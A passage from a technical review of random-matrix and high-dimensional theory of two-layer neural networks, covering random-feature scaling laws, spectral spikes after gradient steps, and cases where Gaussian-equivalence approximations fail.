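The network then needs only enough features to represent N₁ directions. With a million examples, α = 2 and τ² = 1, the best N₁ is about 1,600, and 10,000 features give an error only 8% above that of an infinitely wide network. Rahimi and Recht's 2008 guarantee required p proportional to n for an error of order 1/√n. Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco showed in 2017 that fewer features are enough when the kernel's eigenvalues fall quickly. Defilippis and colleagues used their formula to find the smallest number of features that still gives the best possible rate.

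### Loss and capability

In these models, the test error depends on the data only through the eigenvalues, and on the target only through the sizes of its coefficients. Different tasks with the same eigenvalues and coefficient sizes therefore have the same scaling law, so one can object that we learn little about what a network can do from a power law in its loss.

For example, in Maloney's model with α = 2, the 1,000th variable accounts for less than a millionth of the target's variance. An infinitely wide network fits 0.4% of its contribution with 100 training examples, 29% with 1,000 and 98% with 10,000. If some skill depended on this variable, the network would acquire it fairly suddenly, with almost no visible effect on the loss curve. The objection seems right to me about capabilities, but it is not a reason to doubt the models' account of the loss, which is all they are meant to explain.

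It is unclear whether networks that learn their features obey the same laws for the same reasons. Maloney and colleagues inferred that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their model has a power law and a plateau without it. They acknowledged that the advice on equal growth may not apply in the same way to networks that learn representations. Their model uses the exact optimal output weights, so it cannot describe how loss scales with computing time. Its size is measured by the number of trained weights, p, which excludes the p × d fixed first-layer weights, whereas the scaling laws for language models use the total number of parameters.

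Paquette and colleagues similarly concede that the data's spectrum is one of several influences on scaling, along with the learning algorithm, the complexity of the target and the dynamics of feature learning.

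## What changes when the first layer is trained

The usual objection to the random features model is that real networks change their features during training. With fixed features, the model learns only the linear part of the target when the data are isotropic and n is proportional to d. The earlier tests on trained networks do not resolve this objection, because they start from features that are already trained.

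In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues exactly analyse a partly trained network in the proportional regime. They train the first layer with one step of gradient descent, freeze it, and fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples. This keeps the trained weights independent of the regression data, much as when a pretrained network gets a new output layer for another data set. The trained weights are the random initial weights plus a change that is almost a rank-one matrix.

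### Why one gradient step adds one spike

Ba and colleagues study the network ŷ(x) = w·σ(Fx)/√p on Gaussian inputs. The rows f_j of F start as random vectors of length about 1. The output weights w_j start at random with typical size 1/√p, so the initial output is close to zero. One gradient step on the squared error moves each row by

$$\Delta f_j=\eta\,w_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)\,\sigma'(f_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i ,$$

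where η is the learning rate. Since ŷᵢ is nearly zero, the error is nearly the label itself. The slope σ′ has average μ1, and replacing it with this average leaves

$$\Delta f_j\approx\eta\,\mu_1\,w_j\,\hat\beta,\qquad \hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

The vector β̂ is the same for every neuron, so each row of F moves along β̂ by an amount proportional to that neuron's output weight. The change to F is therefore the rank-one matrix ημ1wβ̂ᵀ.

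The variation of σ′ around its average adds a different, nearly random vector to each row. These vectors can be about as long as β̂, but they point in p different directions, so no single direction accounts for much of their total size. Ba and colleagues proved that the spectral norm of this remainder is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

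For a target g(β·x), where β has length 1, the expected value of yx is b₁β with b₁ = E[zg(z)]. The step therefore finds the direction of the target's linear part. A finite sample adds noise, and the cosine of the angle between β̂ and β is

$$\frac{|b_1|}{\sqrt{b_1^2+\frac dn\big(\mathbb E[g(z)^2]+\tau^2\big)}},$$

where τ² is the variance of the label noise. If g is tanh and the labels are noiseless, the cosine is 0.69 with n = d and 0.89 with n = 4d. If g is even, b₁ is zero and the step finds nothing.

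The rank-one change produces a visible spike in the weights only if it is strong enough to stand out from the random part. The condition is

$$\eta\,\mu_1\|\hat\beta\|>(p/d)^{1/4}.$$

Random matrix theorists call this kind of threshold a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In a tanh network with a tanh target, p = d and n = 4d, the spike appears when η exceeds about 2.4, and the rest of the spectrum does not change. At η = 4, the largest singular value of F is 2.26, above the edge of the random bulk at 2, and its singular vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with β.

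### The size of the step

Papers scale the learning rate differently, so the clearest way to compare step sizes is by how far one row moves relative to its initial length of 1. The table uses Ba's scaling for η.

| Distance moved by a row | Learning rate η | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1/√p | Goes to zero | Test error does not change |
| About 1/√p | Constant | Gaussian equivalence holds, and the network learns only the linear part |
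| Between 1/√p and 1 | Between 1 and √p | The network also learns polynomials along β̂, one more degree at each threshold |
| About 1 | About √p | The network learns more general nonlinear functions along β̂ |
| Far above 1 | Far above √p | The step swamps the initial weights |

After a small step (constant η), two rows share a component along β̂, which adds only about 1/p to an inner product that was already about 1/√d. The rows stay nearly orthogonal, so the higher Hermite degrees still act as noise. Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activations and any fixed number of small steps, the test error matches that of μ₁F₁x + μ*ξ, where F₁ contains the trained weights.

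The network therefore cannot beat the best linear model. Its error is at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part, which for an erf target is 8.6% of the total variance. One training step still improves on untrained features for any ratios of n, p and d, provided μ1 and b₁ are nonzero. This is plausibly because training stretches the features along β̂, so the ridge penalty shrinks the target's direction less. The advantage vanishes when p is much larger than d, where untrained features perform better than they do at smaller p/d.

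In a simulation with 50 small steps, the equivalence predicted the test error well early in training. It can fail when training runs longer, and the theorem does not cover cases where the number of steps grows with n.

### One spike for each polynomial degree

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, studied the steps in between, with η = n^α and α between 0 and 1/2. Each feature becomes σ(fⱼ·x + shift), where the shift is proportional to ηwⱼ(β̂·x). Expanding σ in powers of the shift gives one rank-one term for each degree k, and its entries are proportional to

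$$(\eta w_j)^k(\hat\beta\cdot x_i)^k .$$

These entries have size n^(k(α−1/2)). In a rank-one matrix with n rows and about as many columns, they produce a singular value of order n^(1+k(α−1/2)). The untrained features have singular values of order √n, so the degree-k term stands out when

$$\alpha>\frac{k-1}{2k}.$$

The thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Between 1/4 and 1/3, for example, the feature matrix is approximately the untrained one plus two spikes, one for β̂·x and one for its square. Moniri and colleagues proved that this approximation gives the right training and test errors for ridge regression. Gaussian equivalence fails for the trained features as a whole, but it still applies to the untrained part.

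As α increases, the limiting test error therefore stays constant between thresholds and can drop at each one. At α = 1/4 the network begins to learn the quadratic part of the target, provided σ also has a quadratic part, which tanh does not. The quadratic part of the target does not help the network find the direction. If b₁ is zero, the gradient step does not change the limiting error.

Moniri and colleagues tested this with a shifted ReLU, 1,000 examples, 500 features and 300 inputs. They set the learning rate to η = n^α. At α = 0.29, where η is about 7.4, two singular values separated from the bulk, and their singular vectors aligned with β̂·x and its square. They also compared two targets with the same linear part, adding noise to one and a quadratic term of the same variance to the other. The test errors fell together until α reached about 1/4, then differed. With 1,000 examples, the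 thresholds α = 1/4 and α = 1/3 correspond to learning rates of only 5.6 and 10, so the sharp steps in the theory appear as gradual changes in a simulation.

### One large step

At α = 1/2, the number of spikes is unlimited and the expansion breaks down. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, handled this case by conditioning on one number, κ = v·x, where v is the unit vector along β̂. If all the output weights start equal, every row gains the same component rv, and feature j becomes σ(fⱼ·x + rκ). For a fixed κ this is an ordinary random feature with a shifted activation function. Its Gaussian equivalent is

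$$\mu_0(\kappa)\mathbf 1+\mu_1(\kappa)F_0x+\mu_*(\kappa)\,\xi ,$$

where F₀ contains the untrained weights. The coefficients are the usual ones, computed for the function σ(z + rκ) instead of σ(z). (Cui and colleagues also account for the random remainder of the gradient, which makes the rows slightly longer.)

For an untrained network r is zero, the coefficients are constants, and the features are linear in x plus noise. After a large step, the common term μ0(κ) is a nonlinear function of the input, which the output layer can use directly. With erf activation, averaging over z gives

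$$\mu_0(\kappa)=\operatorname{erf}(r\kappa/\sqrt3).$$

At r = √3 this is erf(κ), so a network with the right step size can fit an erf target almost perfectly. Ba and colleagues had already used this idea to prove an upper bound on the test error. Let δ be the smallest mean squared difference between the target and μ0(κ) over all r. If n is a large enough multiple of d, the error is at most 10δ plus terms of order √(δd/n) and d/n. For erf networks and erf targets, δ is zero and the error falls as d/n. They also proved that tanh networks outperform every linear model on tanh targets. But the bound guarantees an advantage over linear models only if the target's nonlinear part is larger than 10δ, and they expect most targets to need more than one step.

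Cui and colleagues replaced the bound with exact formulas, derived by the replica method. The formulas agreed closely with simulations of the original network with 2,000 inputs. For a sine target, no linear model can have an error below 15% of the target's variance, but the trained networks did.

The formulas also show which functions one step cannot learn. If the first batch is very large, so that v equals β, and the ridge penalty is optimal, the test error is at least the mean squared distance from the target to the best combination of two functions, μ0(κ) and κμ1(κ). Starting with several different output weights improves on this, because each value gives the neurons a different shift and adds two more functions to the combination. Ba's Gaussian output weights have the same benefit, since some of the neurons get a useful shift at any large learning rate.

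In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) proved Cui's formulas for a first batch of at least d^(1+ε) examples, for some ε > 0. When the size of the first batch is proportional to d, the formulas are only approximate, because Cui's model omits some structure in the remainder of the gradient, but the approximation is good in simulations.

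Dandi and colleagues also showed that a large step changes the whole feature spectrum, including its tail, whereas a small step leaves the bulk unchanged. The large step may have this effect because the coefficients in the conditional equivalent vary from one example to the next, and, as noted earlier, random scale factors of this kind can change the sample spectrum. In a tanh network with r = 1, for example, μ1(κ) falls from 0.61 at κ = 0 to 0.19 at κ = 2, because tanh flattens out.

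### Spikes in deeper layers

Gradient steps put spikes into the weights, but spikes can also come from the data, for instance when the inputs form clusters. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, calculated how such spikes pass through random layers. In the recursion of Fan and Wang, each layer first pulls the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix towards 1 and then spreads them out again. A spike survives only if it is still far enough from the bulk after being pulled towards 1.

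If the Gram matrix of the inputs has one eigenvalue at 3 and the rest near 1, a random tanh layer with p = n moves the spike to 4.40 and extends the bulk up to 4. The squared cosine between the new eigenvector and the old one is 0.46, compared with 0.82 when p = 4n. A spike that starts at 2 disappears into the bulk if p = n. Each further random layer can only remove spikes or weaken their alignment with the original signal, and if μ1 = 0 no spikes survive. Wang and colleagues confirmed the predicted spikes in simulations with 5,000 examples and layers of 15,000 units.

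They also analysed the spike that appears in the features when training changes the weights by a rank-one matrix, and how that spike aligns with the labels of new data. Ba and colleagues had conjectured formulas for this spike after a small gradient step.

Spikes created by training can carry information that random features lose. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) studies four clusters in which opposite clusters share a label, so no linear function can separate the labels. With random weights and n proportional to d, the features had spikes, but none lined up with the labels unless the clusters moved further and further apart. Adding a suitable low-rank term to the weights created a spike that lined up with the labels. This requires a nonzero Hermite coefficient c₂. The linear-plus-noise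 equivalent does not capture this effect, so the paper uses a second-order expansion of σ instead.

### Beyond the first step

One step is a small part of training. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) showed that with n proportional to d, one step can learn only a single direction, even if the target depends on several. The theory also needs separate data for the two layers, whereas ordinary training uses the same examples for both. Recent work on longer training has found spikes that behave differently from the helpful spike produced by the first step.

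In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) train both layers by stochastic gradient descent, using one new example per step for a number of steps proportional to d. They split each row of F into a part along the directions the target depends on and a part perpendicular to them. The perpendicular part carries no signal, so one might expect training to add only unstructured noise to it.

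Each training step adds the part of the current input perpendicular to the target's directions to every row of the first-layer weights, multiplied by a number for each neuron. These numbers depend on the prediction error and the slope of σ, which both depend on the target's directions, so they follow a similar pattern across neurons from step to step. As a result, many neurons come to share a few directions that are irrelevant to the target. In a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, trained for 2,000 steps on a tanh target, the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of the weights' perpendicular part was about 63, while the initial bulk of eigenvalues ended at 4.

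The shared directions increase the variance of the predictions, presumably because averaging over neurons no longer cancels their responses to irrelevant inputs. In simulations with ReLU networks, Demir and Doğan got lower test errors by freezing the perpendicular directions than by training them. Their proofs require smooth activations, so they don't cover ReLU.

A useful spike can also disappear later in training. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows this in a linear model with noisy labels, where the matrix to learn has rank one. Some input directions have variance 1 and the others have a much smaller variance, such as 0.01. Gradient descent fits the high-variance directions first, and a spike along the true signal emerges from the bulk. At variance 0.01, the other directions take about 100 times as long to fit, and fitting label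 noise along them requires weights ten times as large. These larger weights widen the bulk, which can then absorb the spike.

Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture that a weak signal never produces a spike, a strong signal produces a permanent one, and a signal of intermediate strength produces a temporary one. In the intermediate case, the best time to stop training is while the spike is present. If all directions have equal variance, any spike that appears is permanent. Simulations with power-law inputs and with nonlinear networks also showed temporary spikes. Similar transitions occur in the Hessian of the training loss, according to work that Coeurdoux and colleagues cite on two-layer networks and on phase retrieval.

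### Scaling laws for learned features

The scaling laws of the previous section assume fixed features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan found in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* that whether training the features changes the exponents depends on the task. They call a task hard if the target lies outside the function space of the network's initial kernel. In the notation above, the sum of βₖ²/xₖ is then infinite, so an infinitely wide network with fixed features would need infinitely large weights to represent the target.

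For easier tasks, feature learning leaves the exponents unchanged. For very hard tasks, it roughly doubles the exponent for training time. Halving a loss that falls as t^(−0.1) takes about 1,000 times as much training, compared with 32 times as much for a loss that falls as t^(−0.2). The paper's experiments with fully connected networks on functions on a circle, and with convolutional networks on images, supported the improvement on hard tasks. Maloney's model is a hard task by this definition, because all the terms of the sum are about the same size. Maloney's conclusion that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws may therefore hold for the existence of a power law but not for its exponent.

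*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives exponents for two small networks whose weights minimize the training loss with weight decay. The first, a diagonal network, multiplies each input xᵢ by two trained weights, aᵢ and bᵢ, and adds up the results, so it can only represent linear functions. For a fixed product θᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, the weight decay penalty λ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and is then 2λ|θᵢ|. Training is therefore equivalent to the lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. The lasso sets small coefficients exactly to zero, whereas ridge regression on isotropic data shrinks all coefficients by a similar factor.

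The second network has quadratic activations, and weight decay acts in the same way on the eigenvalues of the matrix that it learns. In both cases the inputs are isotropic, the labels are noisy, and the target's coefficients or eigenvalues fall as i^(−γ), with γ > 1/2. Let m be n for the diagonal network and n/d for the quadratic one. With the best weight decay, the test error falls as

$$m^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}$$

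until m reaches about d^(2γ), and as d/m after that. These are also the best rates that any method can achieve, up to logarithms for the diagonal network. With γ = 1, the error falls as 1/√m even when m is much smaller than d.

In Maloney's model, the power law in the error came from the inputs' covariance. Here the inputs have no preferred directions, and the power law comes from the target, because training can keep the large coefficients and discard the rest. With too little weight decay, the network fits the noise, and the test error peaks when m is close to d.

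The spectrum of the trained weights reflects the same selection. For the quadratic network, it is the spectrum of the target plus noise, shifted down by a threshold, with everything below zero set to zero. Defilippis and colleagues use this to explain why power-law tails in trained weights tend to accompany good generalization. Their formulas rely on equations proved only in proportional limits, although simulations agreed with them far outside those limits. It is unknown whether the same exponents apply to a ReLU network because, unlike both networks here, it has no exact translation into a classical estimation problem.

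## Where the Gaussian equivalent gives wrong answers

A large gradient step breaks Gaussian equivalence by changing the first layer. The equivalence can also fail with a random first layer, because of the inputs, the labels or the number of examples and features. Hu and Lu's proof requires the prediction w·σ(Fx) on a new input and the projection u·x that determines the label to be jointly Gaussian, so cases where they are not are a good place to look for failures.

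The linear-plus-noise formula μ0 + μ1Fx + μ*ξ is a special case of a broader approximation, a Gaussian vector with the same covariances as the real features and labels. The broader approximation can be right even when the formula is wrong. This happens often in ridge regression because the square loss uses only second moments.

### Clustered inputs

Pictures of shoes resemble one another more than they resemble pictures of shirts, so image data form clusters. The standard model of such data is a Gaussian mixture, in which each input is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) studies four clusters whose centres are the corners of a square around the origin. Opposite corners have the same label, a pattern called XOR ("exclusive or"), so no straight line separates the two labels.

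If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction and the centres lie at distance r from the origin, a classifier that knows the centres errs with probability ½(1 − erf(r/2)²), or 14.5% at r = 2. A ReLU network with four hidden units came close to this error for every r after training on a number of examples proportional to d. Random features with n and p proportional to d beat chance only if r grows faster than d^(1/4), and at a fixed r they need on the order of d² examples.

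The Gaussian equivalent correctly predicts that the random features model learns nothing here. The contributions of opposite clusters cancel, so the label has zero covariance with every input coordinate, and ridge regression on a linear function of the input plus noise learns nothing either.

In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) asked when a single Gaussian can replace a mixture. They gave the inputs random labels of ±1 and studied the training loss, since the test error is always 50% when labels are random. For features of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the training loss was indistinguishable from that of Gaussian features with the same covariance, for both squared and hinge loss.

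With squared loss and no penalty, this agreement can be explained without Gaussian theory. Regression projects the n labels onto a p-dimensional subspace, which leaves a fraction 1 − p/n of their variance unexplained for any features of full rank. This is the same fraction that Pennington and Worah had found.

For other losses, Gerace and colleagues proved the equivalence for clusters that share a covariance. The centres do not matter because of a symmetry. Flipping every label turns the trained weights w into −w, and both sets of labels are equally likely. The average prediction on a cluster is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, and in the limit it is zero for every cluster. If the clusters also share a covariance, the predictions have the same Gaussian distribution on all of them, as they would for a single cloud.

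Real labels are usually related to the clusters. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) studies labels that depend on a projection β·x of mixture inputs. The training and test errors still equal those of a single cloud if the clusters share a covariance, the loss and the labelling rule are symmetric under a change of sign, and β is unrelated to the centres, as a random direction is in high dimension. If β points partly towards the centres, the errors differ.

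For ridge regression on two clusters with centres ±m and identity covariance, they found the exact size of the gap. Suppose that the labels are noiseless, the target lies entirely along m, and κ is the effective penalty. Their formula for the test error on the mixture, divided by the error on a standard Gaussian cloud, then reduces to

$$\frac{(1+\delta^2)(1+\kappa)^2}{(1+\delta^2+\kappa)^2},\qquad \delta=\|m\| .$$

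One of the simulations, with 1.2 examples per dimension, has κ = 1. The ratio is 0.89 when the centres are at distance 1 from the origin and 0.56 when they are at distance 2, so the single Gaussian overstates the error, especially at distance 2.

The gap arises because the standard Gaussian cloud has the covariance of one cluster, which leaves out the distance between the clusters. A single cloud with covariance I + mmᵀ reproduces the formula of Pesce and colleagues exactly, for every β. The gap also vanishes when n exceeds d and λ goes to zero, because an unpenalized fit applies no shrinkage. Logistic regression showed a similar gap in simulations with 500 dimensions, but there matching the covariance is not enough in general, because the trained weights depend on the whole distribution of the predictions.

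Pesce and colleagues also tested real images, with labels generated by a random linear function of the images' features. After a random feature map, the test errors for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed the prediction for a single Gaussian. With raw CIFAR-10 pixels, wavelet features or orthogonal projections, the test error clearly deviated from this prediction, which they attribute to clusters with different covariances. The training error of unpenalized regression matched in every case, but this is weak evidence of Gaussian behaviour because the projection argument also applies to label noise.

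The natural fix is to replace the data with a Gaussian mixture that has the same mean and covariance in each cluster. According to *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023), the training and test errors depend only on these means and covariances if the prediction on a new input from any cluster is approximately Gaussian. The paper applies this result to random features and to images from generators.

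Mai and Liao (2024) showed in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* that even the equivalent Gaussian mixture can give the wrong classification error. Their inputs are linear combinations of d independent factors, a few of which depend on the label. Each of these informative factors equals s·y + e, where y = ±1 is the label, s is the signal strength and e is noise of variance 1. They proved that the classification error matches that of the equivalent Gaussian mixture only if e is Gaussian for every informative factor. The other factors can have almost any distribution, because each contributes little to the prediction.

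Suppose there is one informative factor with s = √2, as in one of their simulations, and e is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label times the factor is then 2.41 or 0.41, so the sign of the factor always gives the right label. With Gaussian e, the sign is wrong 7.9% of the time. A trained classifier also picks up noise from the other factors. If this noise has standard deviation 0.25 when the classifier's weight on the informative factor is scaled to 1, the error is 2.4% with e = ±1 and 8.5% with Gaussian e. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the error is higher with e = ±1 (17.4%) than with Gaussian e (15.9%).

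Training with the square loss gives, in the limit, the same classifier on the real data as on the Gaussian mixture, so it cannot use the gap between 0.41 and zero. Training with the logistic loss can, and in a simulation with 800 examples, 200 inputs and a two-valued factor, it was more accurate than the square loss with the best penalty. The logistic loss had no advantage on the equivalent Gaussian mixture, where the square loss is known to be optimal. Mai and Liao studied linear classifiers on the inputs themselves, but a random first layer would probably not remove the effect, because the output weights can recover the informative factor from the linear part μ1Fx.

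### One dominant input direction

For isotropic inputs and p proportional to d, random features can learn only the linear part of the target. Demir and Doğan showed in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition* that one strong input direction can change this. Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 + θ along a unit vector v and 1 in all other directions. The label is a function of G, the projection u·x scaled to variance 1. The alignment between the label and the strong direction is α = u·v.

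Let ρᵢ be the correlation between G and the input fᵢ·x of feature i. By the rule for Hermite polynomials of correlated Gaussians, the average prediction for a given G is

$$\mathbb E\big[w\cdot\sigma(Fx)\,\big|\,G\big]=\sum_{k\ge0}c_k\Big(\sum_{i=1}^p w_i\rho_i^k\Big)h_k(G).$$

If w has length of order 1, the sum over i in the degree-k term is at most of order √p·ρᵏ, where ρ is the typical size of the correlations. For isotropic inputs ρ is about 1/√d, so when p is proportional to d the linear term remains and the quadratic term shrinks like 1/√d. If the inputs have a strong direction that coincides with u, ρ is about √(θ/d). At θ = √d this is d^(−1/4), and the quadratic term no longer vanishes.

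Demir and Doğan proved that the linear-plus-noise formula gives the right errors for ridge regression as long as

$$\frac{\theta\,|\alpha|}{\sqrt{1+\theta\alpha^2}}$$

stays bounded as d grows. If the label direction coincides with the strong direction, this allows only a bounded θ. If u and v are unrelated, α is about 1/√d and the condition holds for every θ up to √d, which is as far as the theorem reaches. An input direction with a large variance is therefore harmless unless the label depends on it.

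Past this threshold, the right surrogate has a polynomial in place of the linear function:

$$\sum_{k<l}c_kh_k(Fx)+\text{independent noise}.$$

If no correlation ρᵢ exceeds the order of d^(−1/l), terms up to degree l − 1 are enough. A term of degree k matters only if the activation and the target both have a nonzero Hermite coefficient of that degree. For example, with a ReLU target and θ = √d, the linear formula predicted the error of tanh features but not of ReLU features, because tanh, unlike ReLU, has no degree-2 term.

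The simulations used d = 400 and p = 500, and compared the best possible linear activation with the best cubic one. At θ = 20, the two had nearly the same test error for α up to 0.3, and the cubic one was clearly better for α above 0.6. At α = 1, the gap between their errors opened at a θ of about 11. The theoretical threshold concerns growth rates, so it does not predict these values. For some training set sizes, ReLU features did worse than the best linear activation because of their double descent peak.

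Demir and Doğan also classified CIFAR-10 images as airplanes or cars, using 3,072 features and 4,000 examples. They varied the correlation between images and labels by randomizing the labels to different degrees. The polynomial surrogate tracked the test error throughout, while the linear formula became less accurate as the correlation grew.

This failure can't be detected from the feature covariance, which stays close to μ1²F(I + θvvᵀ)Fᵀ + μ*²I for any alignment. Only the covariance between features and labels changes with the alignment. Since Demir and Doğan use the square loss, Gaussian features that match both covariances would still give the right error.

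### Quadratically many examples and features

By the same formula, the quadratic term for isotropic inputs is at most of order √p/d. This bound is of order 1 when the network grows faster than the input dimension, with p proportional to d². The network can then represent quadratic functions of the input, and it needs on the order of d² examples to learn their d(d + 1)/2 coefficients.

In this regime, the degree-2 part of the features plays the role that the linear part plays when p is proportional to d, and degrees 3 and higher act as noise. With d = 50 and p = 1,250, the degree-2 part acts like a linear layer whose inputs are the 1,275 quadratic Hermite polynomials. Its contribution to the covariance, c₂²(FFᵀ)^∘², has eigenvalues ranging from about 0 to 4c₂², so it is no longer close to a multiple of the identity. The linear part has only 50 directions, with variances of about 25μ1², so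 the regression learns them almost perfectly.

Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz proved in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) that when n and p grow like powers of d, the error of ridge regression equals that of a Gaussian model with the same covariances. They warned that this would not hold in general for other losses and penalties, and Wen and colleagues explained why in December 2025.

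Their simplest example is linear regression on all the quadratic Hermite polynomials, the limit of a very wide network with a quadratic activation. Any predictor of this kind has the form

$$\frac{x^\top Bx-\operatorname{Tr}B}{\sqrt2}=\sum_i b_i\,h_2(v_i\cdot x),$$

where B is a symmetric d-by-d matrix with eigenvalues bᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ. The terms of the sum are independent. If every eigenvalue is small compared with the length of the whole list, the central limit theorem applies and the prediction is nearly Gaussian.

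Suppose first that the target is a quadratic function with random coefficients. Its coefficient matrix has only small eigenvalues, and so does the fitted function's. The target and the prediction are then jointly Gaussian, so the Gaussian equivalent is accurate.

Now suppose that the target is h₂(u·x), which depends on a single direction and corresponds to the matrix uuᵀ. Ridge regression finds a multiple of uuᵀ plus a remainder with small eigenvalues, so the prediction behaves like

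$$a\,\frac{G^2-1}{\sqrt2}+b\,G' ,$$

where G = u·x and G′ is an independent standard Gaussian. The first term has a shifted chi-squared distribution, and adding more dimensions does not average it out.

The fourth moment measures how far the prediction is from Gaussian. If the squares of the eigenvalues add up to 1, the prediction has variance 1 and fourth moment 3 + 12Σbᵢ⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A single eigenvalue gives 15, while 50 equal ones give 3.24. For variables with variance 1 built from Hermite polynomials of one fixed degree, the Fourth Moment Theorem guarantees that the whole distribution converges to a Gaussian if the fourth moment tends to 3.

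Wen and colleagues tested the consequences on ReLU networks with d = 50 and n = 1,250. One target was 1 + 2h₂(u·x) + h₃(u·x), and the other was a random polynomial whose coefficients had the same total size in each degree as the first target's, so both have the same Gaussian equivalent. They trained with squared or hinge loss and measured test error as mean squared error or the share of wrong signs.

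| Training loss | Test error | Equivalent correct for one direction? | Correct for random polynomial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Mean squared error | Yes | Yes |
| Squared | Wrong signs | No | Yes |
| Hinge | Mean squared error | No | Yes |
| Hinge | Wrong signs | No | Yes |

The training and test losses both have to be quadratic because the non-Gaussian term can enter through either one. With squared loss in training, the weights depend only on second moments, so the Gaussian equivalent gets them right. But the share of wrong signs depends on the full joint distribution of prediction and target. If the two have correlation 0.9, the Gaussian equivalent puts the share at 14.4%, while the chi-squared form above gives 16.3%. With hinge loss in training, each example's effect on the weights depends on where its prediction falls relative to the margin, so the weights differ from those of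 the Gaussian model. Using mean squared error as the test loss does not correct this difference.

### The conditional Gaussian equivalent

Wen and colleagues repair the model by keeping the signal direction exact and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables. For a label that depends on G = u·x, their conditional Gaussian equivalent has the features

$$\mu_0\mathbf 1+c_1r_1\,G+c_2r_2\,h_2(G)+z .$$

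The vector r₁ has entries fᵢ·u, and r₂ has their squares (fᵢ·u)². The vector z is Gaussian, independent of G, and has the covariance of the features with the direction u removed. Since G is also Gaussian, the model differs from the ordinary equivalent only through the single non-Gaussian variable h₂(G). A target that depends on s directions requires s(s + 1)/2 such variables, one for each square or pairwise product of the s projections. The Gaussian min-max theorems still apply to the large Gaussian part, so exact formulas for the errors remain available.

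The training error of the random features model provably differs from that of the conditional model by at most a power of 1/d. The proof replaces examples one at a time, as Hu and Lu's does, but in two rounds. The first round replaces the parts of degree 3 and higher with Gaussian noise, and the second replaces the degree-2 part outside the signal directions with Gaussian variables. The theorem for the test error also requires the training loss to be curved enough to determine the weights.

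The theorem assumes a polynomial activation, a convex loss with bounded derivatives and a penalty that does not shrink too fast. It also requires the linear coefficient c₁ to shrink slowly with d, which controls the large variances of the linear part. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover the ReLU simulations, but they agree with the conditional model.

The conditional model also corrects predictions of when a network can fit every label. Wen and colleagues trained classifiers of different widths on 1,125 examples with d = 50 and noisy labels that depended on one direction, and recorded how often a network of each width could fit every label. The conditional model closely predicted the boundary between success and failure, while the ordinary equivalent put it in the wrong place. The ordinary equivalent remains correct when no linear projection of the input has a special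 role in the label, as with the random polynomial's degree-2 and degree-3 terms. If n and p grow like d³ or faster, higher-degree polynomials of G also have a non-negligible effect, and the conditional model needs them as additional variables.

The repairs for these failures all single out a few numbers that describe an input and treat everything else as Gaussian. These numbers are the cluster label for a mixture, the values of the informative factors for Mai and Liao's data, u·x for Wen's networks, and the projection on the learned direction after a large gradient step. If every input is multiplied by a random scale factor, the number is that factor, according to work by El Karoui and others that Mai and Liao review.

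The common condition is that, given these numbers, the prediction on a fresh input is nearly Gaussian. The simple equivalent also requires the signal to be Gaussian and to shift the prediction only linearly. Mai and Liao object that the condition involves the trained weights, so one cannot verify it from the data distribution. Their criterion, Gaussian informative factors, avoids this problem but applies only to their model.

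### Labels that no linear function separates

The four clusters that Refinetti and colleagues studied also show what the linear-plus-noise formula misses in the spectrum. Cranston and colleagues replaced it with a quadratic equivalent, which expands the activation around the noise. For an input z + m, where m is the cluster centre and z is the noise,

$$\sigma(f\cdot z+f\cdot m)\approx\sigma(f\cdot z)+\sigma'(f\cdot z)\,(f\cdot m)+\tfrac12\sigma''(f\cdot z)\,(f\cdot m)^2 .$$

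The first term produces the bulk of the spectrum and sometimes a spike unrelated to the clusters, such as one caused by differences in input length. The linear term changes sign between opposite clusters, so its spikes distinguish clusters that have the same label. The quadratic term is the same for opposite clusters, and only its spike can align with the labels.

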